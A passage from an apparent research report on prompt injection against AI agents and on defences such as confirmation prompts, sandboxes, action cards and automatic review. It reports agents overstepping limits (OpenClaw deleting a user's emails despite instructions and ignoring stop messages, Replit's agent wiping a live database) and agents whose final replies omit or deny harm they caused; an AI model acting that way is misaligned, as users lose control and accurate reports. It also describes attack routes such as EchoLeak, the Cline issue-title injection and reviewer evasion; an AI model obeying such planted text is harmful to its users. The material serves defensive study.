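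These studies do show that people don't ignore every security prompt. Over the same months, Chrome users continued past 70% of certificate warnings but only 18% of phishing warnings. If an agent's software interrupted people only when it had strong evidence of an attack, they might take its prompts as seriously as phishing warnings. However, the software would not warn them about attacks it did not recognise. Even so, if it prompted users for only half of all harmful actions and they refused 90% of those, it would stop 45% of attacks, the same share as in the invented case, with far fewer interruptions.

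Technical skill may not make people more likely to heed warnings. Akhawe and Felt found that Linux users, whom they assumed to be more technical, continued past 35% of Firefox's phishing warnings, compared with 9% for Windows users, though Linux gives no extra protection against phishing. Users of Chrome's most experimental version continued past 55% of malware warnings, more than twice the usual rate. Most of the evidence on agents comes from software developers, who may also be confident enough to ignore warnings.

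People may also be habituated to an agent's prompts before they see the first one. *The Fog of Warnings* (2025), which reports three experiments, found that people who had learned to dismiss ordinary notifications also paid less attention to security warnings they had never seen before, unless the warnings looked different or required a different kind of response. People would bring years of this habit to a prompt with a familiar box and an "OK" button, which could be one reason Anthropic's testers refused so few dangerous commands even early in their sessions.

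## Incidents and attacks found outside the laboratory

People have planted thousands of prompt injections on public web pages, but few are designed for theft, and incident catalogues list few confirmed victims. In most of the best-documented cases, the user would never have seen a confirmation prompt.

### Injections on public web pages

In April 2026 Google published the results of a search for prompt injections in Common Crawl, a public archive that saves 2 to 3 billion web pages a month. Software first looked for familiar phrases such as "if you are an AI". Most of the matches were harmless, such as articles about prompt injection. Google's Gemini model then classified each passage by its purpose and by whether it looked out of place on its page, and people checked the results.

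Most of the real injections were pranks, business promotion, guidance on how to summarise the page, or attempts to keep AI systems away. A small number were attempts to steal data, and some were instructions for the agent to delete the user's files. Google considered these malicious attempts unsophisticated.

The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google published no counts, so the rise could mean 30 more injections or 3,000, and the share of injections that were malicious is unknown. Google also didn't say whether it adjusted for the size of each month's archive. An archive of 3 billion pages is 50% larger than one of 2 billion, so a change in size alone could produce a rise like this.

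For *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses, about half of Common Crawl's October 2025 archive, for 3,963 telltale phrases. They reviewed the matches, many of them in groups, and confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages of every million searched. Those pages came from only 285 hosts (roughly, websites). They found more injections through two search engines for internet-connected servers, which brought the total to 15,387.

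| Apparent aim | Injections | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system, mostly by making it output nonsense | 8,894 | 57.8% |
| Restrict use of personal or copyrighted content | 4,093 | 26.6% |
| Expose bots | 3,096 | 20.1% |
| Unclear | 2,632 | 17.1% |
| Promote a product, source or person | 1,521 | 9.9% |
| Extract secrets or hidden instructions | 13 | 0.1% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because some injections had several aims. Khodayari and colleagues class disruption, promotion and extraction as offensive, which makes between 58% and 68% of the injections offensive. But the most common injection just tells the model to return random numbers, and about 78% of all injections were in the site owner's own content. Many owners seem to be trying to stop software from copying their pages. The 157 injections with destructive commands, such as deleting a database, and the 13 extraction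 attempts together make up about 1% of the total.

Planted text succeeds as an attack only if an agent reads the page, follows the instruction and has a tool that can carry it out, and every safeguard fails. To test whether models follow the instructions, Khodayari and colleagues gave 13 models pages containing 100 of the injections and asked for summaries. The models followed the injected instructions in 81 of 5,200 runs (1.6%), with rates ranging from 0.6% for closed-source models to 4.2% for small open ones. The models had no tools and no user to consult, so the test measured how often injections altered an answer, not how often agents attempted a harmful action.

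Both surveys probably missed the most dangerous attacks. They searched for known phrases, but Ye and colleagues found that models now mostly resist crude, familiar commands. Neither survey covered private email, where Ruth's agent would encounter an attack, and a malicious site can show its instructions only to agents. Checking the page before approving an action would rarely help, because nearly nine in ten of the injections that Khodayari and colleagues found were invisible to human visitors.

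Later reports suggest growing criminal interest. In July, Mascellino (2026) reported in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* that the security company Zscaler had found sites with hidden text meant to push agents into making cryptocurrency payments. In August, Underhill (2026) reported in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* that criminals were developing tools for such attacks. However, payments are among the actions for which agents most reliably ask for confirmation.

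### Few recorded victims

Researchers have demonstrated far more prompt injections than victims have reported. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 199 agent incidents first reported between January 2025 and October 2026. Researchers demonstrated 89 of these on released products, and 76 of the 89 were prompt injections. Another 72 incidents caused harm in ordinary use. Only two of those were prompt injections, and 62 involved no attacker.

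Language models assigned these labels. Another model relabeled the 72 harmful incidents and agreed on whether there was an attacker in 66 of them. The count of two could therefore be off by a few, but that would not explain so large a contrast. Attackers may rarely try prompt injection or rarely succeed with it. Victims may also fail to notice, or never learn that an injection caused their loss.

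### EchoLeak

The best-known demonstration is EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a company's email and documents. Aim Labs reported it to Microsoft in January 2025, and the fix was in place by June (Willison, 2025, *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*).

In an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, the attacker only had to send an email. When the user later asked Copilot an ordinary question, Copilot could retrieve the email, follow its instructions and place private data inside a web address in its reply. Displaying the reply could then send the data out without the user clicking anything. *EchoLeak*, by Reddy and Gujral, explains that the attack also got past Microsoft's filter for injected instructions. Microsoft's advisory rated the flaw critical, but there was no evidence that anyone had exploited it maliciously,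 according to The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* (2025).

A confirmation prompt for sending email or sharing files would not have helped, because Copilot did neither. The software could have asked before contacting any outside address, but replies often contain links and images, so users would have had to review many harmless requests. Blocking automatic contact with outside addresses would protect users without prompting them.

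Newer models resist this kind of attack better. When Wang and colleagues rebuilt EchoLeak as a simulation, no model they tested leaked the data. Across 12 rebuilt injection attacks on released products, five recent models caused harm in 2 of 180 runs. The models did worse when the researchers reran eight of the attacks with product details missing from the original reports. Four of the eight succeeded against the most vulnerable model. These results measure how often models were hijacked in simulations with no person present.

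Data can still leak during an ordinary reply. TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages* describes a September 2026 demonstration by Check Point Research. While ChatGPT answered the victim's question, it fetched data from their Gmail account and passed it to the attacker's account through an internal service that both could reach. OpenAI has since closed that route.

### The deleted inbox

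In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, asked an agent called OpenClaw to suggest emails to archive or delete. Yue added "don't action until I tell you to", according to TechBriefly (2026). The agent had behaved well for weeks on a test inbox, but it deleted more than 200 emails from Yue's real inbox. Krebs on Security (2026) describes screenshots of Yue messaging the agent to stop. It kept going until Yue ran to the computer hosting it.

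The real inbox was much larger, so the software condensed the conversation to make it fit, which removed Yue's instruction. Nobody had attacked the agent. Yue called the episode a "rookie mistake" (Ahmed, 2026, *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’*).

Yue had asked the model to check first, but no software enforced the request. A rule that blocked every deletion until Yue approved it would have worked however long the conversation became. Yue would have seen a prompt for the first deletion and would probably have refused, having asked only for suggestions. This is the clearest case here in which an enforced confirmation prompt could have prevented the harm.

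Agents can also break a rule that is still in their context. Wang and colleagues ran eight simulations based on incidents in which an agent had disregarded its user's explicit instruction. Two OpenAI models never repeated the harm, but the other three repeated it in 23% to 30% of runs. In a separate test on simulations that the models had already failed repeatedly, they still caused harm in 67% to 80% of runs when the user's message restated the rule.

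### Two attacks with confirmed losses

In early 2026 a prompt injection helped an attacker tamper with Cline, a popular coding agent. Cline's developers had set up a separate agent, built on Claude, to sort bug reports filed on GitHub. Anyone could file a report, and the agent could run shell commands. Krebs on Security, citing the security firm grith.ai, reports that on January 28 the attacker filed a report whose title contained an instruction to install a package.

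In *Post-mortem*, Cline's own account, Rizwan (2026) explains how an attacker who controlled that agent could use other weaknesses to get the credentials for publishing Cline's software. A researcher reported the flaw on January 1, but Cline did not act until he made it public on February 9. The team then deleted the wrong credential and left the exposed one active. On February 17, someone used it to publish an altered version of Cline that also installed OpenClaw on users' computers.

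LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) reports about 4,000 downloads of that version in the eight hours before Cline replaced it. The damage could have been much worse, but OpenClaw is a legitimate program and Cline found no theft of user data.

Cline's agent for sorting bug reports ran unattended, so nobody was there to confirm its commands. A person approving each command might well have wondered why sorting a bug report required installing a package, but the agent was meant to save people that work. Once the attacker had the credential, a confirmation prompt in the agent would have come too late, because publishing the altered version didn't require the agent. Cline removed the agent and decided that any replacement would have read-only access and no shell.

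In May 2026 an attacker took about $150,000 in cryptocurrency from a wallet linked to Grok, xAI's chatbot. OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026) says the attacker used a Morse code message on X to trick Grok and Bankrbot, an agent that manages crypto wallets, into making the transfer. Here too there was no user to ask to confirm the transfer. According to BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet*, Bankr's founder said that nobody at xAI administered the wallet and that Grok's X account controlled it entirely. About 80% of the money has since been returned.

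In the far larger theft from the exchange Binance in October 2026, attackers took over an employee's computer with malware and then used the company's internal AI tool themselves, according to The Block's *Binance says hackers used fake job interview, internal AI tool* (2026). This does not appear to have been a prompt injection.

### Which harms would trigger a prompt

The table sorts the harms by whether a typical product would show a confirmation prompt.

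| Harm | Example | Would a prompt appear? |
|---|---|---|
| Data leaks while the agent reads or replies | EchoLeak | Usually not |
| The agent gives a false or slanted answer | Planted text that promotes a product | No |
| The agent acts under earlier blanket approval | Shell commands by Cline's bug-sorting agent | No |
| The agent asks the user to approve the action | A payment to a stranger | Yes |

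Coverage is at or near zero in the first three rows. Yue expected to be in the last row but had no enforced rule to ensure it.

None of the incidents described here shows a user refusing or approving an attacker's action. Wang and colleagues came closest with a simulated user who approved only actions requested in the task. With that safeguard, none of the five models caused harm in 27 runs each. The simulated user was designed to make the right decision, so the result suggests that the safeguard covered the harmful actions well in those scenarios, but it doesn't measure how often real people refuse. The safeguard also seems to have made one model, GPT-5.6-luna, less likely to finish its tasks. It finished 7 of 27 with confirmation and 94 of 234 without any defence.

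A real prompt may also leave out the danger. Wang and colleagues examined 164 harmful runs by two models and found that the agent never named the hazard in its own text before the harmful step. One simulation was based on a July 2025 incident in which Replit's agent deleted a customer's live database. In the simulation, the agent overwrote live data by running a project's tests, because the tests and the live site shared a database. A user asked to approve "run the tests" would probably have agreed.

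### Attacks missing from the agent's reply

If no confirmation prompt appears, the agent's final reply may be the user's only chance to notice an attack. *Will the User Ever Know?* (Lee, Kim and Lee, August 2026) divides successful injections into overt ones, which the final reply reveals, and covert ones, which it does not. The attack success rate is the sum of the overt and covert rates.

Researchers tested four models on 949 pairs of user tasks and attackers' goals from AgentDojo. In 2,087 successful attacks that used existing methods, whether the attack was overt or covert depended largely on what the agent did last. In 71% of the overt cases, the agent stopped after the attacker's task and reported it. In 68% of the covert cases, it returned to the user's task and reported only that. An attack designed to encourage this behavior raised the covert success rate by 4 to 12 percentage points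 over the strongest existing attack.

The study had no human participants. A language model classified each reply by whether it revealed the attack. Real users might overlook a brief mention, so the covert rate is closer to a minimum for the share of attacks they would miss if they saw only the reply.

A covert attack can still trigger a confirmation prompt, but if Ruth approves the action by reflex, she may get a good summary of her mail and no sign that the allotment plan has gone. Agents also fail to report other kinds of damage. In the simulations by Wang and colleagues, the final message omitted or denied the harm in 77 of 136 harmful runs with Gemini 3.5 Flash.

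### Refusals that nobody records

Incident records can't measure how well confirmation prompts work, because a refusal that stops an attack is rarely recorded. Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) collected 487 public records of agent failures and vulnerabilities in *The Agent Incident Registry*, and they note that "controls that hold are seldom reported". For 390 of the records, the sources don't show whether any safeguard worked.

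Among the registry's cases in which a generative AI agent acted, real harm occurred in 2 of the 25 where the action required approval and in 32 of the 59 where the agent was fully autonomous. This seems to favour confirmation, but Kumar and colleagues warn that the records can't show whether autonomy caused the difference. Of the 25 approval cases, 23 were researchers' disclosures or demonstrations, which rarely harm anyone whatever the safeguards. The other two both involved real harm.

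Prompts could also look useless because refusals are missing from public reports. Suppose 1,000 hijacked agents ask for approval and users refuse 900 times. The 100 approvals may lead to incident reports, all describing prompts that failed, while the 900 refusals go unreported. If users had refused only 100 times, there would be more reports, but they would still all describe prompts that failed.

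## Trials of alternatives: fewer prompts, clearer prompts and automatic review

Incident records can't show how well confirmation prompts work, so evidence on how to improve them has to come from tests. Designers have tried showing users fewer prompts, making each prompt describe the action accurately, and having a second model approve or reject actions in the user's place. Most of the results are about software, because only Anthropic's planted-command experiment recorded how real people respond to a dangerous request.

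### When to interrupt the user

In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) studied when users should check an agent's work to save time. They first watched eight people supervise agents that mostly ran to the end without asking anything, which seven of them disliked. When a result was wrong, people usually looked back through the steps for the first mistake, told the agent how to fix it, and waited while it redid the work from there. More frequent checks leave fewer steps to search and redo, but each check also takes time.

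Their model balances these costs. Suppose the user has checked everything up to step *i*. If the next check comes after step *j*, the expected time to finish is

*C* + *P*₀*V*(*j*) + Σ *Pₘ*[(*m* − *i*)*D* + *F* + (*j* − *m* + 1)*R* + *V*(*m* − 1)].

*C* is the time one check takes, and *P*₀ is the chance that the agent has made no mistake since step *i*. *Pₘ* is the chance that its first mistake came at step *m*, and the sum covers every step from *i* + 1 to *j*. *D* is the time to inspect one step, *F* the time to explain the correction, and *R* the time to redo one step. *V*(*k*) is the shortest expected time to finish from step *k*. The calculation works backwards from the end of the task, choosing the *j* with the lowest total each time.

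In the experiment, 48 people supervised simulated agents that shopped online, edited images and played a cooking game. Each person did each kind of task once with scheduled checks and once with only a final check, and most runs contained a planted mistake. Scheduled checks cut the average task time from 265 seconds to 229 (13.54%), and 39 people (81%) preferred them. They shortened the task by about 29% when the mistake came early but lengthened it by 4.5% when the mistake came late.

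The experiment measured time and preference, not security. Most participants (83%) agreed that the checks helped prevent harmful errors, but no attacker took part, and the errors were ones like editing the wrong part of an image.

The schedule would also be a poor defence against attacks because its checks come after the agent has acted. An agent can correct a wrong item in a shopping basket, but it can't take back Ruth's allotment plan once it has sent it. The model also places fewer checks at steps the agent usually gets right on its own, and an injected instruction can cause harm at those steps. Zhou and colleagues suggest mandatory checks for high-stakes actions as future work.

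### Sandboxing

Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) introduced a sandbox for Claude Code that lets the agent read files and write inside the project folder, but blocks network access by default. The operating system enforces these limits, so the agent can run most commands inside them without asking for permission. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, the sandbox cut permission prompts by 84%.

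That figure is for prompts, not attacks or refusals, but fewer prompts could in theory make people more alert. Suppose one of every 100 prompts was for a harmful action, and that prompt is among the 16 that remain. In the earlier signal detection example where both kinds of error are equally bad, a user with the best threshold would then refuse 36% of harmful actions instead of 10%. Yan's participants showed no such gain from fewer prompts, although that study was a weak test of the idea.

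Sandboxing can also prevent harm without anyone having to refuse a request. In February 2026 an Anthropic researcher, as a planned exercise, tricked a colleague into giving Claude Code instructions that looked like routine work but included one to read the colleague's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude Code did so in 24 of 25 attempts. A confirmation prompt would have asked for approval from the same person who had just pasted in the instructions. Anthropic concludes that only limits on the agent's environment would have prevented this, such as blocking the outgoing message or keeping the credentials out of reach.

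These limits have also failed. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, runs code in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with no access to most of the user's files. The machine could contact only approved addresses, including Anthropic's own service. An outside researcher hid instructions and an account key in a file, and the agent uploaded the user's other files to the key's account. Anthropic now blocks requests that carry any key other than the session's own.

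In three other cases, researchers found that a project folder could make Claude Code run an attacker's code before asking whether the user trusted the folder, so the prompt came too late to stop it.

A sandbox helps a coding agent more than it would help Ruth's email agent. Code can often run without a network connection, but an email agent needs access to the mailbox and usually a way to send mail. Sandboxing could keep the agent away from Ruth's other files, but if the allotment plan is in her mailbox, something else has to stop the agent from forwarding it.

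### Showing the action that will run

A confirmation prompt may misstate the action the user is approving. *The Verifiable Action Card* (Irshad, Mughees and colleagues, 2026) introduces a prompt for browsing agents that doesn't rely on the agent's description or the page's labels. When the agent is about to submit a form, ordinary software reads the destination, recipient, amount and any attached file from the form itself. The browser shows these details in its own interface, where the page can't change them, and "Deny" is the default. Just before the form is submitted, the software compares the recipient and amount with what the user approved, and cancels the action if either has changed.

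The software also marks an action as high-risk if the form contains an outside recipient or an amount that the user's request didn't mention, or if the request didn't call for any lasting action.

In one test, a button labelled "Save draft" transferred 5,000 to a stranger. An ordinary prompt based on the label would ask the user to approve saving a draft, while the card would show the transfer, the stranger's address and the amount.

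The researchers wrote 24 scenarios, 13 with attacks and 11 with legitimate tasks, and tried them on five models with different kinds of prompt. The table combines the results.

| Prompt | Attacks that succeeded | Legitimate tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78% | 80% |
| Based on the page's label | 72% | 77% |
| Verifiable Action Card | 0% | 78% |

Across the five models, the success rate ranged from 68% to 100% without a prompt and was 0% with the card. The 100% came from a model with only seven usable trials across all conditions. The two models with the most trials had rates of 68% and 83% without a prompt.

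A simulated user, rather than people, answered the prompts and was designed to deny every action that the card marked as high-risk. Software that automatically blocked those actions would have produced the same result. The 0% shows that the card exposed the harmful actions in these scenarios, but not that people would have refused them.

Real refusal rates could give very different results. With the card in place, agents still attempted the harmful action in 76% of the attack trials. If people refused only 13.6% of these attempts, as Anthropic's testers did, about 66% of attacks would succeed. If they refused 77% to 93%, the rate at which browser users heeded malware and phishing warnings, about 5% to 17% would succeed. As long as the card's high-risk label remains rare, it makes the card more like those warnings than an ordinary confirmation prompt is.

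It might not remain rare. The card blocked none of the legitimate tasks, but these were simple forms or tasks in which the user had named the recipient or amount. If Ruth asks her agent to send the plan "to my neighbour" without giving an address, the card would flag the address whether it was the right one or the stranger's false one, and she would still have to notice the difference.

Many of the attacks also needed no injected instruction. The agent did what the user had asked, but on a deceptive form. Training a model to ignore injected instructions may not stop these attacks, which is a good reason to check the form itself.

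Showing the exact action helps less with shell commands, as the "make clean" example from Wu and colleagues shows. They built Caper, a system that first runs each command in an isolated container. It records which files the command changes, which secrets it reads and which addresses it tries to contact. A language model then reads a short report of these effects and allows or blocks the command. If the model blocks it, Caper restores the container to its earlier state.

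Harm occurred in 6.7% of 682 coding tasks with Caper and in 14.8% to 21.2% with six existing systems, including Claude Code's auto mode. The researchers also wrote 102 tasks in which a harmless-looking tool destroyed a file. Caper allowed harm in 7.8% of these, compared with at least 35.3% for the existing systems. It wrongly blocked 1.0% of matching tasks in which the tool was safe. Caper can't undo anything that leaves the container, so it keeps the network off. Wu and colleagues did not test whether people would make better decisions if they saw the same report.

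### How auto mode decides

In auto mode, Anthropic's Claude Code allows three kinds of action without review: using read-only tools, actions that match a narrow allow rule, and edits to files inside the project. A second model reviews everything else, including shell commands and web requests. It first makes a quick yes-or-no decision, leaning towards blocking, and reasons in more detail only about the actions it flags.

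The reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or anything its tools returned. This keeps an attacker's email out of the reviewer's input and prevents a hijacked agent from persuading the reviewer, but it also removes useful context. If Ruth asked her agent to send the plan to her neighbour and the agent used the false address, the reviewer would see her request and an action that plausibly matched it, but not that the address came from a stranger's email.

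When the reviewer blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

The error rates mentioned earlier come from tests of the full review that Anthropic published in March 2026. The review wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls by Anthropic employees' agents and missed 17% of 52 overreaching actions. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The overreaching actions were ones that employees had refused at the time or Anthropic had flagged later, so the test left out overreach that nobody noticed. The review also missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out.

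Anthropic could have caught more overreach by blocking more harmless work. The quick check alone missed only 6.6% of overreaching actions, but it blocked 8.5% of ordinary ones, about 21 times as many as the full review. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer correctly classed the action as dangerous but wrongly classed it as approved by the user. For example, it could treat a request to "clean up" some proposed changes as permission to overwrite the project's history.

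Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at Gusto, a company that uses auto mode, included at least one block, and takes this as evidence that the review is useful. But if the 0.4% error rate for harmless actions also applied at Gusto, a session with 26 such actions would have about a 10% chance of at least one mistaken block. The Gusto figure is therefore compatible with auto mode having stopped very little harm.

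In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) found a much higher miss rate of 81.0% on tasks written to be unclear about what the agent was allowed to do, partly because auto mode doesn't review edits inside the project.

### Automatic review under attack

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions and gave Anthropic some of those that got past auto mode. Anthropic then gave auto mode's reviewer more information, such as whether a code repository was public. Apollo tested the new version on both the attacks it had shared and a set Anthropic had never seen. Across the two sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

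Some of that improvement could have come from tuning the reviewer to the shared attacks. On the unseen set, the new version caught about half of the attacks that the old version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. If the old version also missed 12% of the attacks in that set, the new one missed about 8%, so most of the improvement seems to carry over to new attacks. These tests measured how well the reviewer blocked harmful actions, not how often an attacker could get an agent to attempt them.

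Trajectory Labs, another outside company, tested agents and automatic review together at Anthropic's request. It ran 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each on Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5. With auto mode on, none of the attacks succeeded.

However, the average success rate with permission checks turned off was only 0.09%. If that average covers the same three models, that is two successes in 2,160 attempts. Auto mode could then have prevented at most two, so most of the protection came from the models themselves.

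The same test is more informative about OpenAI's automatic review, because GPT-5.6 Sol was easier to hijack. Attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time when Codex had full access and 5.83% of the time with its automatic review, a 69% reduction. OpenAI released a new version of the review shortly before Anthropic published these results, so the figure may be out of date.

The comparison between the companies is less clear. Trajectory Labs developed the attacks against Claude Opus 4.7, so they weren't written for any of the tested models. Trajectory Labs also used its own browser tools instead of the companies' products, which have further safeguards. Nobody adapted the attacks to auto mode, and the earlier results with the stronger version of Shade show how much a better attacker can matter.

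*Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested the reviewer separately from the agent by instructing an agent to propose the harmful actions in AgentDojo's attacks and recording which ones auto mode allowed. Auto mode would have let through 74 of 581 attacks (12.7%). A simple list of the tools each task needed, with no limits on how the agent used them, would have let through 99 of 609 (16.3%). Auto mode was only somewhat stricter than the list on these attacks, though the agent didn't propose every harmful action and the two sets of attacks differed slightly.

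Auto mode only slightly reduced the share of harmless tasks the agent completed, from 92.4% to 89.0%. Auto mode was not originally built for tasks like AgentDojo's. The researchers also presented each action without the steps that would normally precede it, so the reviewer had less context than in real use.

Auto mode allowed every action when Sharma and colleagues put the instruction to propose it in the user's message instead of the agent's standing instructions. Allowing what a user directly requests is reasonable, but it means auto mode offers little protection when an attacker tricks a user into pasting in malicious instructions, as happened to the Anthropic employee.

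If auto mode also missed 12.7% of the 100 hijacks in the invented case, about 13 attacks would succeed, compared with 88 if users saw confirmation prompts and refused as often as Anthropic's testers did. The gap could be much smaller against an attacker who studies the reviewer. Later in August 2026, *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (Willison, 2026) reported an attack on auto mode found by the security researcher Johann Rehberger, who said it worked 80% of the time.

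Automatic review is nevertheless replacing prompts in more products. In October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans. Its published error rates are for Claude Code, so they may not hold for someone like Ruth, who asks an agent to handle email.

### Meta's Rule of Two

A designer can also limit what an agent is able to do, so that a successful hijack causes less harm. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) lists three properties that are dangerous in combination:

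- The agent processes content from untrusted sources.
- It has access to private data or sensitive systems.
- It can change things or communicate with the outside world.

Meta says an agent should have at most two of these properties in a session until models can reliably detect and refuse injected instructions. An agent that needs all three should not work without human approval or some other reliable check.

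Ruth's agent has all three. Meta uses a similar email assistant as an example and suggests several ways to change it. The agent could read messages only from trusted senders, which would have kept the stranger's email out of its input. It could also send mail only to trusted recipients, which would prevent it from forwarding the plan to the stranger, whatever instructions the email contained. Neither measure depends on Ruth noticing anything, but each makes the agent less useful.

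The rule also allows the agent to send mail to anyone if a person approves each draft. The protection then depends on the refusal rate again. Meta recognises this weakness and gives the example of a user who blindly confirms a warning.

An agent can switch from one pair of properties to another during a session. For example, it might search the web without access to private data, then permanently lose its ability to communicate before gaining that access. The loss has to be permanent because any instruction it read on the web may still be in its prompt.

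Meta published no test results for the rule, so its effect on attack success can't be compared with that of the other approaches. Cline's decision to give any replacement for its bug-sorting agent read-only access follows similar reasoning, but one company's response to an attack doesn't show how well the rule works.

Designers can also misjudge which properties an agent has. Microsoft Copilot and Claude Cowork, for example, could both send data out by unexpected routes. The rule isn't meant to prevent false answers, such as a summary that presents a fake invoice as genuine.
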